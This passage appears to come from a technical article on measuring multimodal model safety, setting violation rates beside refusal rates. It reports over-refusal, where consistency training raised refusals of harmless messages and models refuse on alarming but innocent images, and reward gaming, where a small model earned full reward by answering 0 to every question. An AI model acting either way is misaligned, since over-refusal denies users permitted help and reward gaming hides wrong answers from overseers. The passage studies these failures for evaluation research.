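Repeated runs are a rough substitute. If a border lowers the probability of refusal from p = 0.99 to p′ = 0.70, the model still usually refuses, but the excess (p − p′)² is about 8%, which a test with enough requests can detect.

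In a change relation, a model's internal state can move too little. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a direction in the internal state that largely determines whether a model classifies a combination as safe. When a model detected a hazard but classified both images as safe, the hazard moved the state only 13% to 24% as far along this direction as it did in correctly classified pairs. When the model did not detect the hazard, the state moved only 1% to 3% as far. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so an output test cannot distinguish them.

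The researchers strengthened the model's attention to the image tokens that pointed most towards danger, which corrected 32 of 59 verdicts that had missed a hazard the model had detected. After an output test finds such a failure, a developer could use such measurements to decide what to repair.

### Reporting violations beside refusal rates

Developers can also train models to be consistent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained language models to behave the same way with or without irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as leading questions. They used the model's own responses as training data, which keeps the data up to date. But if some of those responses are unnecessary refusals, training on them could make the refusals more consistent.

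Rewarding agreement alone can teach a model to give consistent but wrong answers. In an experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model received a reward when its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to give 0 as the final answer to every question, and received the full reward. In both published examples, the model's reasoning contained the correct answer.

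*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this kind of reward favours whatever answer the model already prefers, right or wrong. Refusing everything would be the equivalent, for safety decisions, of answering 0 to everything.

Consistency training has had a milder effect on refusals. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave consistently with its own explanations, and the model's refusal rate on harmless messages from real users rose from 1% to 10%. The training did not use altered images, so the result shows only that a consistency objective can make a model refuse more harmless messages.

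Researchers had already found a related problem in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks can ignore important changes as well as react to irrelevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that training classifiers of handwritten digits to withstand small changes could make them ignore changes to which digit an image shows.

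A violation rate should therefore always appear beside the refusal rates on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. Suppose a developer tries two ways of making a model more consistent:

| Version | Violation rate | Clearly harmful requests refused | Clearly harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| Training A | 3% | 99% | 38% |
| Training B | 4% | 95% | 4% |

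Training A has the lowest violation rate, but the last column shows that much of its consistency comes from refusing harmless requests. The violation rate cannot show this because it gives only a minimum for the number of wrong decisions.

Measuring the two refusal rates requires labels, but only for cases that annotators can decide quickly. With 200 harmless requests, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that an image can move the refusal threshold in either direction, so both sets of requests should include the original and the altered images.

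Some harmful requests should be harmful only because of what the image shows, since otherwise a model that ignores images could do well on all three measures. Some harmless requests should contain alarming but innocent details, like those in MOSSBench, to catch models that refuse whenever they detect a weapon or a wound.

The three rates should stay separate, because a combined score could improve even while the model refused more harmless requests, as long as violations fell far enough. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, for example, reports refusals of safe and unsafe images side by side, using 5,000 pairs.
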